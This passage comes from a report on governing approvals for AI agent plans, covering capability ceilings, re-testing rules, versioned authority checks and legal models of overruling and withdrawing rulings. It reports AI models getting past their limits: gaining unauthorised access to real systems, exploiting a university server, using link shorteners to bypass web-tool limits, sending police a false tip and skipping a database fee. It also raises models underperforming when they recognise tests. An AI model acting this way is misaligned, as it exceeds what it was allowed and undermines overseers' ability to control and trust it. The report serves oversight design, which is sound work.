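The October round had only 11 tasks, all from one research organisation, so the gap might be smaller or reversed on other work. But any ceiling on the index would have treated the two models the same, which would have badly misled a company whose risk depended on this kind of work. Hong and colleagues point out that models may also do better on benchmarks than in practice because developers train them for the benchmarks.

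Ability can vary even within one occupation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code to run finished models. A test for Ruling 12 should therefore consist of changing settings on servers like the company's own, not of programming in general.

Tools and permissions are the easiest of the four to check, and an agent can't hide them by doing badly on a test. A limit on permissions also stays in force when the model improves. But different agents can do very different things with the same permission to run scripts, so a company that checks only permissions would miss the change that made Ruling 12 stale. Ruling 12 therefore needs both fixed limits on access and a test of what the agent can do within them.

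### When a test understates ability

Developers want high scores on ordinary benchmarks, so they have good reason to get the best out of the model. But when a plan is allowed only if the agent scores below a capability ceiling, a careless test that misses some of the agent's abilities makes it look safer than it is. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, calls this "under-elicitation" and tells developers to minimise it. Their tests should match the tools the model will have in use and the skill of the people who might misuse it.

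Allowing only one attempt is a common cause of low scores, but an agent with a whole night to work can usually try more than once. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) includes a stricter method in which a model passes if any of five attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

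Even a perfect record of failure leaves some doubt. If an agent fails every one of n independent attempts, the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval for its success rate is

1 − 0.025^(1/n).

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) gives an invented example in which 25 failures in a row put an upper limit of 13.7% on an agent's success rate, and 60 put it at 6.0%. The 60 attempts in Ruling 12 therefore show only that the agent probably succeeds less than 6% of the time. To bring that limit down to 1%, it would have to fail 368 times in a row. A company could reasonably accept 6% here because the agent is told to break in during the test but has no such instruction at work. It would need a stricter limit for an agent that might try to break in without being told to.

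*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a similar precaution for licensing AI systems in dangerous settings. Each system is scored in five areas, including human control and record-keeping. The lower end of each score's confidence interval has to be above the threshold for that area, so a high score in one area can't make up for a low score in another. For a ceiling on ability, the upper end of the interval should be below the limit instead.

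The success rate in the ceiling matters too. OpenAI found that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. A ruling that held until the agent could complete such tasks "at least half the time" would still have been in force in October, even though the agent was succeeding almost half the time. That threshold is sensible for judging whether an agent is useful but far too lenient for judging whether it is dangerous, so Ruling 12 counts the longest run in any of 20 trials.

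A model may also do worse on purpose if it recognises a test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had. This doesn't show that the model held back. But a ceiling based on a test is reliable only if the agent tried its hardest, and reviewers have less reason to assume it did if it can tell a test from real work. Evidence from ordinary use offers some protection, because an agent whose log shows 300 changes in one night has crossed the ceiling, whatever it scored in the test.

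New tools can make an AI system more capable even when the underlying model stays the same. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes an experiment in which GPT-6.2 Astra directed robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. When researchers let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10 attempts, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, but a company that had tested only the original controls would have greatly underestimated what the model could do.

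### Deciding which changes need a new test

Testing everything after every change would be safe but expensive, and engineers who have to wait for tests may stop reporting small changes. Aviation has long had rules about this. Engineers use software tools to build and check the programs that run on aircraft, and a standard called DO-330 sets out when a tool that has already qualified must do so again. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes three cases:

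| What has changed | What DO-330 requires |
|---|---|
| Nothing: same tool, requirements and surroundings | No requalification |
| Only the surroundings | No requalification if the applicant shows that the new surroundings are equivalent and the tool's requirements still apply |
| The tool itself | Requalification of the parts that an impact analysis identifies as affected |

A tool has to requalify if a change affects how its output supports the safety of the aircraft, even if the change alters only one line. Before a qualification carries over to a new environment, the applicant must show that it should. A rule like this might have saved the first Ariane 5, which reused Ariane 4's guidance software nearly unchanged on a different flight path. For Ruling 12, the team that relies on the approval would have to show that test servers with shared keys are equivalent to isolated ones, which it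 couldn't do.

Zietsman wants the same default for the documents that govern AI agents, such as their standing instructions. The analogy with ordinary software is weaker for the agents themselves. Engineers can trace which functions a change affects in an ordinary program, but they can't do this reliably when a neural network is retrained, because a small adjustment may improve a skill that nobody was working on. A company should therefore repeat every test that depends on a model whenever that model changes.

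Srivastava's R-BED, a method for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, has a more detailed version of this idea called the Evidence Validity Register. Each piece of evidence has an entry that lists the exact configuration tested, the date, the owner, a date for the next review, and the components on which the evidence depends. The owner classes each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, the effect on the evidence follows from a table:

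| Dependency | Very small change (patch) | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means that the evidence can't support a new decision until someone repeats the test, though it can support an existing approval until a set deadline. If the evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported counts as unresolved, and whoever authorised the system must reconsider the decision. An approval can't expire later than the evidence behind it.

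Ruling 12 would need at least two entries. The evidence that the agent loses track after 40 changes depends on the model, and the evidence that the servers are isolated depends on the network. When engineers share the keys, the evidence of isolation becomes invalid, but nobody needs to repeat the test of the agent. A new model would require repeating that test but would leave the evidence of isolation valid.

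The register works only if somebody has recorded the dependency. If an entry lists no dependencies, Srivastava requires a retest after any change larger than a patch, which partly guards against omissions. This safeguard doesn't cover a premise that has no entry, because there is nothing to mark as invalid.

Somebody also has to judge how large a change is, and version numbers are a poor guide. The update from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 raised the index score from 166 to 174, more than half a year's progress at the average rate, and the score on a difficult programming benchmark from 56.3% to 69.9%. A company that treated the update as minor because of its version number would have retested evidence that it should have thrown out. It would be safer to treat every new model as a major change until the tests show otherwise.

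Srivastava also acknowledges that many patches can add up to a large change without triggering a retest. R-BED leaves each organisation to set a limit on the total change. For Ruling 12, the company could compare the current configuration with the one last tested, rather than with last week's, so that ten small changes would count as one large change.

Nobody has tested whether R-BED leads to better decisions. Its worked example, a customer service agent that issues refunds, is invented, and the paper's script only confirms the arithmetic. Srivastava acknowledges this and lists seven hypotheses for others to test.

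### Approvals already in the queue

If the company installs a stronger model while an approved job waits in a queue, Ruling 12 no longer covers the job, but the job may still carry the old approval. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes numbering successive versions of an agent's authority to prevent this.

The system keeps a record of what an agent may currently do, based on the evidence that still applies to that agent. The record has a version number, which goes up by one whenever those permissions change. Each approval carries the version number that was current when the system issued it. Just before the action, a checkpoint next to the resource compares that number with the record's current one. If they differ, the checkpoint rejects the action, and the agent has to apply again.

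In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41. While the order waits in a queue, the system lowers the agent's trading limit because of new evidence, and the version becomes 42. The checkpoint then rejects the order. Nobody has edited the trading policy, so a check that looked only for policy changes would have let the order through.

A second counter covers changes that affect a particular action but not the agent's general authority, such as a manager withdrawing approval for one order. The main version number is less precise because there is only one for each pairing of an agent with the person or organisation it acts for. A change to the trading limit therefore also cancels queued actions that don't depend on that limit. For Ruling 12, a new restriction on one group of servers might stop the night's work on all of them. This is inconvenient but safe,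 provided the agent can reapply quickly.

Version numbers share a weakness with cancelled certificates. A server has to connect to the central record to find out whether version 41 is still current, and if the connection fails, it has to refuse the job. The version can also change in the short gap between the check and the action. Shajari notes that comparing numbers can't close this gap if an outside service carries out the action without taking part in the check.

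Shajari has tested the design in software, so it is further along than R-BED. The tests used prepared scenarios with a trading agent and a simulated broker. They checked whether authority shrank when evidence stopped applying, recovered when the evidence returned and stayed the same after irrelevant changes. They also checked whether the local checkpoint rejected outdated orders before they reached the broker. The tests show that the program can work as intended in cases its designer chose, but not how it would perform in real markets, with several outside services or on another kind of work. The system can raise the version number only after it detects a change, so it would fail if engineers shared login keys without telling anyone.

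### Official rules for reusing safety findings

The EU code applies precedent to whole models. A developer may skip or shorten parts of its risk assessment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Three conditions must hold for each type of risk. First, the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. Second, the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk. Third, the developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards or new tools, that would make the new model materially more dangerous.

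A safety finding for a more capable model can support approval of a less capable one. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker describes a developer that trains large, medium and small models together. If the developer shows that the largest is safe and gives the others similar safeguards, it can rely on that finding for the smaller ones. It can't use a finding about the smallest model to approve the largest.

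The code also limits chains of approvals in which each model relies on the one before it. A reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment itself, so a model that skipped parts of it can't become the reference for the next one. However, a model that was on the market before the code came out in July 2025 can also serve as a reference, even if it never had a full assessment, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

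In its own assessments, a developer must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would stop holding. It must update its report to the EU's AI Office if one of those conditions occurs, if the model's abilities or uses change materially (for instance through new tools or further training), or if better tests cast doubt on the old results. When the developer deliberately makes a material change, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions for models that haven't changed or will soon have a more capable successor.

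The code covers models, not the plans of companies that use them, so it contains no guidance on what to do about Ruling 12. But if the developer were willing to share its list of conditions, that would be a good starting point for the ruling's list of events.

Developers have set similar triggers in their own safety policies. Under its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of further training. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months of improvements from further training and similar methods. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covered every new frontier model the company planned to release, regardless of any increase in compute, and existing models if a significant change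 in deployment made the earlier report no longer reasonably applicable. Only OpenAI's trigger would cover something like the shared keys, because the other two depend only on changes in the model.

When a model crosses a developer's capability threshold, the developer usually strengthens its safeguards and can still release the model. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and released the model with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Similarly, a company could keep Ruling 12 in force after the agent passes 80 changes, on the condition that an engineer is on call. By then, the company should already have tested this extra safeguard against an agent of the new strength.

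The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to AI medical devices before the manufacturer makes them. Congress gave the agency this power in December 2022. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their risks and benefits. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, it might use images from a new scanner to retrain a program that reads X-rays, as long as the program still finds a stated share of tumours. A significant change outside the plan normally needs a new application.

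Zietsman considers these plans the closest any regulator has come to setting conditions on how long an approval stays valid. They are optional and mostly guard against a device getting worse. Finding more tumours than expected, without more false alarms, makes a program better, but an agent that works far longer than expected may not be an improvement. A ruling that approves upgrades in advance therefore needs an upper limit on ability as well as a lower one. With both limits, the company could install a new model every month without a reviewer reopening Ruling 12 each time.

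### Moving the ceiling

A team whose agent has outgrown the ceiling will want to raise it. It may have a good reason, such as a reliable new program for checking the logs that might let an engineer verify 200 changes before work begins. A single run in which the new agent made 200 changes and nothing went wrong is a poor reason. Reviewers should treat a higher ceiling as a new ruling, with its own reasons and evidence, and refuse to raise the ceiling just because the models have improved.

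Sometimes the ceiling should be lowered. If the engineer who reads the logs leaves and nobody takes over, even 40 changes are too many. The list of events therefore needs to include changes to the people and checks the ruling depends on, as well as changes to the agent and the servers.

A test can become less useful over time. Once every new model scores close to the maximum, the score no longer separates a safe agent from a dangerous one, and developers may also have trained their models on the test questions. Some tests are unreliable from the start. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch recently graded four benchmarks, found three of them flawed, and lacked the information to judge four more. Replacing a test means setting a new ceiling, because a score of 80 may indicate a different level of capability on the new test.

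Limits on a single agent are also easy to get around by using more agents. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 helper agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system. If 1,000 agents each made the 80 changes that Ruling 12 allows, one engineer would need more than 1,300 hours to check the log of 80,000 changes. The limit should therefore apply to the total number of changes all agents make in a night.

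## Overruling and withdrawing a ruling

Expiry dates and capability ceilings retire a ruling only on conditions set in advance. Suppose an engineer discovers at the end of month 5 that the test servers share login keys with the live system. A 180-day expiry date would leave Ruling 12 in force for another month, and a capability ceiling that didn't mention the network could leave it in force for longer. Somebody needs the authority to end the ruling that day. Everyone who relies on it then has to be told, and the software that checks plans has to stop applying it.

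### Words for a ruling's status

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, publishes rulings on how tax law applies to particular facts, and its staff may use them as precedents. The IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin No. 2026–10* (2026) defines nine terms for the effect of a new ruling on an old one. Six of them would be useful in a ruling library:

| Term | What the IRS means by it | Effect on later AI plans | When it would suit Ruling 12 |
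|---|---|---|---|
| Revoked | The old position was incorrect, and a new ruling states the correct one | Nobody may cite the old ruling | The servers already shared keys in month 0 and nobody checked |
| Obsoleted | The old ruling no longer settles future cases, usually because the law has changed | Nobody may cite it for new plans, though it was sound when made | Engineers set up the shared keys later |
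| Modified | The new ruling changes the substance of the old one | Only the changed version applies | Overnight work may continue if an engineer is on call |
| Superseded | The new ruling only restates the old position | The same plans pass, but under the new ruling | The company merges several server rulings into one |
| Distinguished | The new ruling points out an essential difference from the old one | The old ruling still covers plans like the original | An engineer cites it for deleting backups, which nobody can undo |
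| Suspended | The IRS will not apply the old ruling until some future event | No approvals until that event | Engineers are finding out what the shared keys unlock |

These terms match the earlier distinction between wrong, stale and misapplied rulings. The company should revoke a ruling that was wrong from the start, obsolete a stale one, and distinguish one that somebody has cited for the wrong plan. The choice of term affects how far back the company has to look for damage.

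Agencies don't all use these words the same way. The ATF, the US agency for alcohol, tobacco, firearms and explosives, states that revoked rulings have no further effect, but it uses "superseded" more widely than the IRS, including for some rulings that extend an old one. A ruling library therefore needs its own written definitions, especially if software will act on them.

Partial changes cause the most confusion. If the company modifies Ruling 12 in a separate document, a reviewer who finds only the original will miss the new condition. The IRS can avoid this problem by modifying and superseding a ruling, which puts everything still valid in one self-contained text.

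The IRS also restricts which decisions become precedents. Its staff may not cite unpublished rulings in other cases, and the agency warns them against reusing a published ruling unless the facts are substantially the same. A company could likewise approve a single plan and note that nobody may cite the approval, so that even if it was a mistake, no later plan could pass because of it.

### Who may overrule whom

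An engineer who finds the shared keys may not have the authority to overturn an approval that the company's safety board made. Di Florio and colleagues model this kind of authority with a set of courts and two relations between them. Let H contain every pair of courts in which the first is higher than the second, and B every pair in which the first court's decisions bind the second. In common law systems such as England's,

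H ⊆ B ⊆ H ∪ I,

where I pairs each court with itself. Higher courts always bind lower ones, lower courts never bind higher ones, and a court may or may not be bound by its own past decisions. A court can overrule any lower court. It can overrule itself only if its own decisions don't bind it.

In this model, an otherwise binding precedent is not binding if a court with the necessary authority has overruled it, or if the court that made it ignored a binding precedent without authority to do so. Lawyers call the second kind of decision *per incuriam* ("through lack of care"). If the remaining precedents still conflict, the latest decision of the highest court prevails.

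For example, suppose the hypothetical company has a review desk for everyday requests and a safety board above it. The desk is bound by its own rulings and the board is not. By month 10 the library holds three rulings on overnight server work, all with the same recorded factors:

| Ruling | Month | Made by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | Desk | Approval |
| 30 | 8 | Board | Refusal |
| 35 | 9 | Desk | Approval, citing Ruling 12 |

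The stronger agent's plan to reorganise the servers now reaches the desk. It has the same factors again, so the a fortiori rule makes all three rulings relevant (a refusal carries over to any plan whose case is no stronger). Ruling 30 overruled Ruling 12, because the board is higher than the desk and decided the other way. Ruling 35 is per incuriam, because it went against Ruling 30, which bound the desk, and its only support was Ruling 12, which the board had already overruled. Only Ruling 30 is left, so the desk must refuse the plan. A program that followed the latest ruling, or the majority, would have approved it.

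The result changes if the desk made Ruling 30 itself. The desk is bound by its own decisions, so it would have had no authority to go against Ruling 12 by refusing in month 8. The model would then discard the refusal and keep the stale approval, even though the reviewer who refused was right about the servers.

*When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) presents an earlier version of the model, in which a court that normally follows its own decisions can overrule them in a particular case if certain conditions hold. Its example is the UK Supreme Court, which usually sits in a larger panel when it departs from one of its earlier decisions. A company could let a single reviewer on the desk overrule an approval after finding that a premise has failed, but require a larger panel to overrule a refusal, because wrongly ending a refusal is the more dangerous mistake.

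A careful refusal can also fail to overrule an earlier approval. Suppose the board had recorded its reason in Ruling 30 as a new unfavourable factor, "servers share keys with the live system". Ruling 12 would not have applied to the plan before the board, because that plan had an unfavourable factor the original plan lacked. The board would have distinguished Ruling 12 and left it in force. If the form for the reorganisation had no box for shared keys, Ruling 12 would apply to the new plan and Ruling 30 would not, so the desk would have to approve it. The board therefore can't rely on a contrary decision to retire an old approval. It has to name Ruling 12 and state its new status.

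The model can also produce a tie. Two decisions from the same day or week may count as simultaneous, since neither court could have read the other's reasons. If they come from the same court and point in opposite directions, the model allows either outcome. For AI plans, it is safer to refuse the plan until somebody resolves the conflict.

### When courts think overruling is justified

The US Supreme Court says it needs more than disagreement with an old decision to overrule it. *The Supreme Court's Overruling of Constitutional Precedent* (Murrill, 2018) describes what else the Court has considered: whether the old decision was well reasoned, whether lower courts can apply its rule, whether it fits with related decisions, whether the facts or people's understanding of them have changed, and how much people have relied on it. The Court has never given a complete list or said how it weighs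 these considerations, so it is hard to predict when it will overrule a decision.

In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the US Supreme Court overruled two decisions, from 1967 and 1992, that had stopped states from making retailers collect sales tax unless the retailer had a physical presence in the state. Changed facts were important to the ruling, since online shopping had transformed retail and states were losing up to an estimated $33 billion a year. The majority also thought the 1992 decision had been wrong from the start. The Court didn't have to choose between these reasons, because an old decision can be both wrong and out of date.

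In other cases the facts stayed much the same but people came to understand them better. *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896) accepted racial segregation on trains on the assumption that it did not mark Black passengers as inferior. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Court cited modern research on the harm segregation does and rejected anything in *Plessy* to the contrary. The equivalent for a ruling library is discovering in month 10 that the test servers had shared keys with the live system since before month 0.

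Another reason to overrule a ruling is that people can't apply it consistently. In 1976 the Court protected states from some federal laws in areas of "traditional" government activity. It abandoned this test nine years later because lower courts couldn't agree on which activities were traditional. A ruling that lets an agent make "routine" changes could fail for the same reason, even if the agent and the servers haven't changed.

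The main argument against frequent overruling is that people need to be able to plan. Courts also risk looking political if the law changes whenever new judges arrive. In a 1944 dissent, Justice Owen Roberts complained that the Supreme Court's decisions were becoming like a restricted railroad ticket, "good for this day and train only".

That is close to how an approval for an AI plan should work, since it should hold only for a particular configuration and a limited time. Court precedents guide millions of people who can't ask a judge before they act, whereas teams that use a ruling library can get a new decision in a few days. The older an AI approval is, the more the running system usually differs from the one reviewers assessed, while some judges have argued that a court precedent deserves more respect with age because society has adjusted to it. A failed premise should therefore be enough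 to end an approval, without the "special justification" that the Supreme Court looks for. The Court's higher standard is better suited to overruling a refusal.

### How far a developer can rely on a permission

Even if a ruling should be overruled, people may have spent money or made promises because of it. The Supreme Court gives such reliance the most weight in property and contract cases, and much less in cases about procedure and evidence.

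*Janus v. AFSCME* (2018) shows how a claim of reliance can fail. The Court overruled a 1977 decision that had let states require public employees to pay fees to a union they hadn't joined. Unions and employers had negotiated contracts relying on that decision. As Murrill explains, the Court answered that free speech mattered more, that the contracts would expire within a few years, that the old rule was too unclear to rely on, and that criticism in earlier opinions had served as a warning.

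Most of these answers apply to permissions for AI systems. Safety can outweigh a team's convenience, and short approval periods limit how much anyone can lose. A company can also give the warning in advance by stating in every ruling that it may withdraw the approval at any time if a premise fails.

A dispute in June 2026 concerned the approval of a whole model. Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, went offline days after Fable's release. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the head of Amazon had told the Treasury secretary that the models could be jailbroken, meaning users could trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's deployment. An administration official replied that the company had known a jailbreak was possible and had released the model anyway.

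US tax regulations contain a useful test for such disputes. A taxpayer can ask the IRS for a letter ruling, which states how the law will apply to a transaction the taxpayer is planning. If the IRS later revokes the ruling, it normally doesn't apply the change to what the taxpayer has already done, as long as five conditions hold: (1) the taxpayer left out or misstated no material facts; (2) the facts turned out to be materially the same as those in the ruling; (3) the law has not changed; (4) the ruling was about a transaction that had not yet happened; and (5) the taxpayer relied on the ruling in good faith and would be harmed by a retroactive change.

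By this test, Anthropic's claim depends heavily on what it told officials about jailbreaks. The claim would fail if the company knew of a specific, serious jailbreak and kept it from officials. General knowledge of the risk would not defeat it, because developers and governments both know that determined users can often get round a model's safeguards. If Anthropic disclosed what it knew, the government would have little basis for punishing it over the days when the model was available.

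But even a developer with a perfect claim of reliance is protected only for past conduct and has no right to keep running a system that has turned out to be dangerous. The same test would excuse the team that ran the original agent under Ruling 12 while the servers were isolated. It would give much less protection to the team that upgraded the agent and kept citing the ruling, because the facts had materially changed.

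Reliance can still affect how a withdrawal happens. In 2020 the US Supreme Court held that the government had to consider reliance before ending a programme that protected about 700,000 immigrants from deportation, but could decide that other concerns mattered more. A company withdrawing Ruling 12 could ask what the team needs. If the danger is immediate, the company should stop the agent that night and lend the team an engineer to make the changes by hand. If reviewers have only found a badly written condition, they can give the team two weeks' notice.

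### Withdrawing for the future and for the past

Legal systems differ on whether a change applies to past events. The IRS applies its published rulings retroactively unless it indicates otherwise. When the Supreme Court changes its interpretation of federal law in a civil case and applies the change to the parties, other courts must apply it to every case still open, even if the events happened years earlier. Legislators can limit the effect, as South Dakota did with the law at issue in *Wayfair*. That law did not let the state collect tax for the period before the law took effect, and the Court counted this in its favour.

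An agent's past actions can't be cancelled, so withdrawing a ruling retroactively could mean either blaming people for earlier runs or checking those runs for damage and repairing it. The company should keep these separate. If an engineer who reports shared keys risks punishment for every night the team relied on Ruling 12, the next engineer may keep quiet. Checking for damage is necessary whether or not anyone was at fault.

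How far back the company has to check depends on why it withdrew the ruling. If the ruling was wrong from the start, the company has to check every run since month 0. If the ruling became stale, the check can start from the date the premise failed. If nobody knows that date, the check has to start from the last time somebody confirmed the premise.

This can make a large difference to how long the checking takes. Suppose checking one night's log still takes 40 minutes. If network records show that engineers set up the shared keys at the start of month 8, and the company withdraws Ruling 12 at the start of month 10, there are about 60 nights to check, which would take 40 hours. Without such records, the company has to go back 300 nights, because nobody wrote down whether the reviewers had checked the servers in month 0. That would take 200 hours. Searching the logs for uses of the shared keys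 would be quicker, if the logs record them. The company also has to review later approvals that relied on Ruling 12, and finding them can be much harder.

### Anthropic's suspension of internet access

In October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access for its models in all internal evaluations. On 30 July, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had reported three serious incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A mistake in setting up an outside test environment had left the models connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which testers had deliberately given it internet access.

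An investigation then found more cases. Claude Mythos Preview had exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation, and several models had used link-shortening services to get around limits on their web tools. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes the October decision as extending an existing cutoff to all internal evaluations.

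Suspending the whole class of permissions made sense because the models kept finding actions that no rule mentioned. In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5's instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information, but not from submitting forms. It sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Adding "don't submit forms" to the instructions would not have stopped the link shorteners or the attack on the university's server.

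The suspension has no end date. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that it will last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, so access won't return just because time has passed. However, reliability is hard to measure. In tests, the company's new tools for detecting and blocking unsafe behaviour stopped all the reported cases, but the company already knew about those cases, so the tests are weak evidence of how the tools would handle whatever the models might try next.

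Anthropic also reviewed records of past activity. On 28 September it found the false police tip, 72 days after the model sent it, and said it would keep reviewing. Suspending access for future evaluations would not have uncovered the tip. The review also covered ordinary use inside the company, where Mythos 5 had queried a state agency's database without paying the usual fee. The suspension covered only evaluations, so other safeguards would have to stop a similar plan in everyday work.

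### How agencies withdraw guidance

Government agencies issue a lot of guidance on how they interpret the law, and they can withdraw it in several ways. In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises consumer lending in the United States, withdrew 67 guidance documents at once so that it could review them. In the IRS's terms, this was closer to a suspension than a revocation, because the bureau was still deciding which documents were wrong.

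Withdrawing everything before reviewing it is quick, and it prevents bad documents from causing harm during the review. But it also removes sound documents, and nobody learns what was wrong with the others. If the hypothetical company suspended 67 rulings at once, its reviewers would need more than three working weeks to decide them at four a day, even if they did nothing else. Suspending them all would be reasonable if all 67 depended on a premise that had just failed. If only a few did, the company could find and suspend those and leave the rest in force.

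Once an agency has withdrawn a document, it has to decide whether to delete it. The Administrative Conference (ACUS), whose advice on reviewing old regulations appeared earlier, advises agencies in Recommendation 2021-7 to consider keeping withdrawn guidance on their websites, particularly if people relied on it or need it to understand current policy. It doesn't ask them to post every old document. A label should make the document's status obvious, such as the word "rescinded" across each page or a dated stamp at the top, and links should connect the old document with any replacement.

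ACUS also recommends announcing a withdrawal at least as widely as the original guidance. A company that sent Ruling 12 to four teams and loaded it into two planning programs should send the withdrawal to all six. ACUS counts guidance that has fallen into disuse as no longer in effect. In a ruling library, an unused approval could still cause harm if a planner searching for support finds it.

The US health department, HHS, tried a stricter method. Under a rule that it issued in December 2020 and repealed in 2022, the department treated guidance missing from its online collection as rescinded. Anyone could then tell whether a document was still in effect by looking for it in one place. But a clerical error could rescind a document without anyone deciding to. Treating missing documents as rescinded is a good default for approvals of AI plans but a bad one for refusals, which should last until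 somebody with authority reverses them.

A replacement can also leave a gap. In April 2026 US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank will make bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. Banks had applied the old guidance to many kinds of model, including ones that use machine learning. The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents. A bank that had used the old guidance to justify its checks on an AI agent can no longer cite it as current, and the new guidance doesn't cover the agent.

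The regulators may have had good reasons to deal with a fast-changing technology separately. But a bank could misread the gap as permission to stop checking its agents. When a company replaces a ruling, it should go through everything the old one covered and record whether the new one keeps it, changes it or drops it. Any plans the new ruling drops should go to full review.

### Whether machine reviewers notice that a ruling is dead

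Language models have made mistakes about withdrawn law, though the best-known tests are of older systems. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools that searched real legal documents before answering. One tool answered a question about abortion law with a standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

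*Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested models on 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases in which the later case overruled the earlier one. The models did worse on older cases than on modern ones and often relied on shallow clues instead of following the legal argument. They could put cases in the right order when asked simple questions, but they sometimes gave chronologically impossible answers to open-ended ones.

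Models have improved much since then, so the error rates from these tests are no longer a good guide. But better reading can't solve the whole problem, because withdrawing Ruling 12 doesn't change its text. A reviewer, human or machine, who sees only that text can't know that a later document withdrew it. A model may also have learned from hundreds of old approvals that cite Ruling 12 and only one notice withdrawing it.

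Labels help if they reach the reviewer. Printing a word across each page, as ACUS suggests, works well for people, but software that extracts text from a document may omit or scramble the word. Many AI systems also split long documents into short passages and retrieve only those that seem relevant, so the model may not see a stamp at the top of the first page.

Even a reviewer that almost always notices a label will eventually miss one. Suppose a machine reviewer recognises a withdrawn ruling 99% of the time, and a planner cites the ruling every night. If each night's chance of a mistake is independent, the chance of at least one wrongful approval in a year is

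1 − 0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 97%.

That wrongful approval would then enter the library as a new ruling, with a recent date and no label.

### Checking status at lookup

The library should therefore enforce a ruling's status when a reviewer looks it up, so that the reviewer doesn't have to infer it from the text. Each ruling needs a status field that only authorised people can change. When a machine reviewer searches for precedents, the library should return only rulings that are in force. Every approval based on precedent must cite the number of the ruling it relies on, so that a checkpoint like the one in Shajari's design can confirm the ruling's status just before the agent acts.

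Incident investigators still need retired rulings, so these belong in an archive that approval programs can't search. Investigators also need to know a ruling's status on a given date. Suppose engineers set up the shared keys in month 3 and the company withdrew Ruling 12 in month 5. Runs in months 2 and 4 were both properly approved, but only the first was safe, because the keys were shared by month 4. If the record shows only "obsoleted", both runs look unauthorised. The record should therefore give the dates when the premise failed and when the company withdrew the ruling.

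A yes-or-no check works for only some of the six terms. Software can easily block rulings that the company has revoked, obsoleted or suspended, and it can redirect a reviewer from a superseded ruling to its replacement. A modified ruling is harder to handle because part of it is still valid. The company can do what the IRS does and write a new self-contained text. A distinguished ruling has to stay in force for the plans it fits. The company should add the essential difference to the approval form as a factor, so that the next planner has to answer a question about it.

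Enforcement at lookup does nothing about a stale ruling that nobody has identified, and it can't remove old reasoning from a planner's instructions or from what a model learned in training. A planner could repeat the argument of Ruling 12 without citing it, and a reviewer might find the argument convincing. But the reviewer would then be making a new decision and would have no obligation to approve the plan.

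## Later approvals that rest on a retired one

Once the company retires Ruling 12, the library stops planners from citing it. But other approvals may have cited it while it was in force, and later ones may have cited those. Each of these approvals has its own number and date, and a status check would show that approval as still in force.

### What Ruling 12 leaves behind

Suppose the company retires Ruling 12 in month 10 because the test servers now share login keys with the live system. The agent itself hasn't changed. Four later approvals trace back to Ruling 12. In this graph, an arrow runs from each ruling to the ones that relied on it:

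```
Ruling 12 ──┬──> Ruling 15 ──┬──> Ruling 21
            │                │
            │                └──> Ruling 24 <── Ruling 9
            │
            └──> Ruling 18
```

| Ruling | What it approves | What its reviewers examined |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Changing settings on the test servers and restarting them, overnight with nobody watching | Only the restarts, since Ruling 12 covered the rest |
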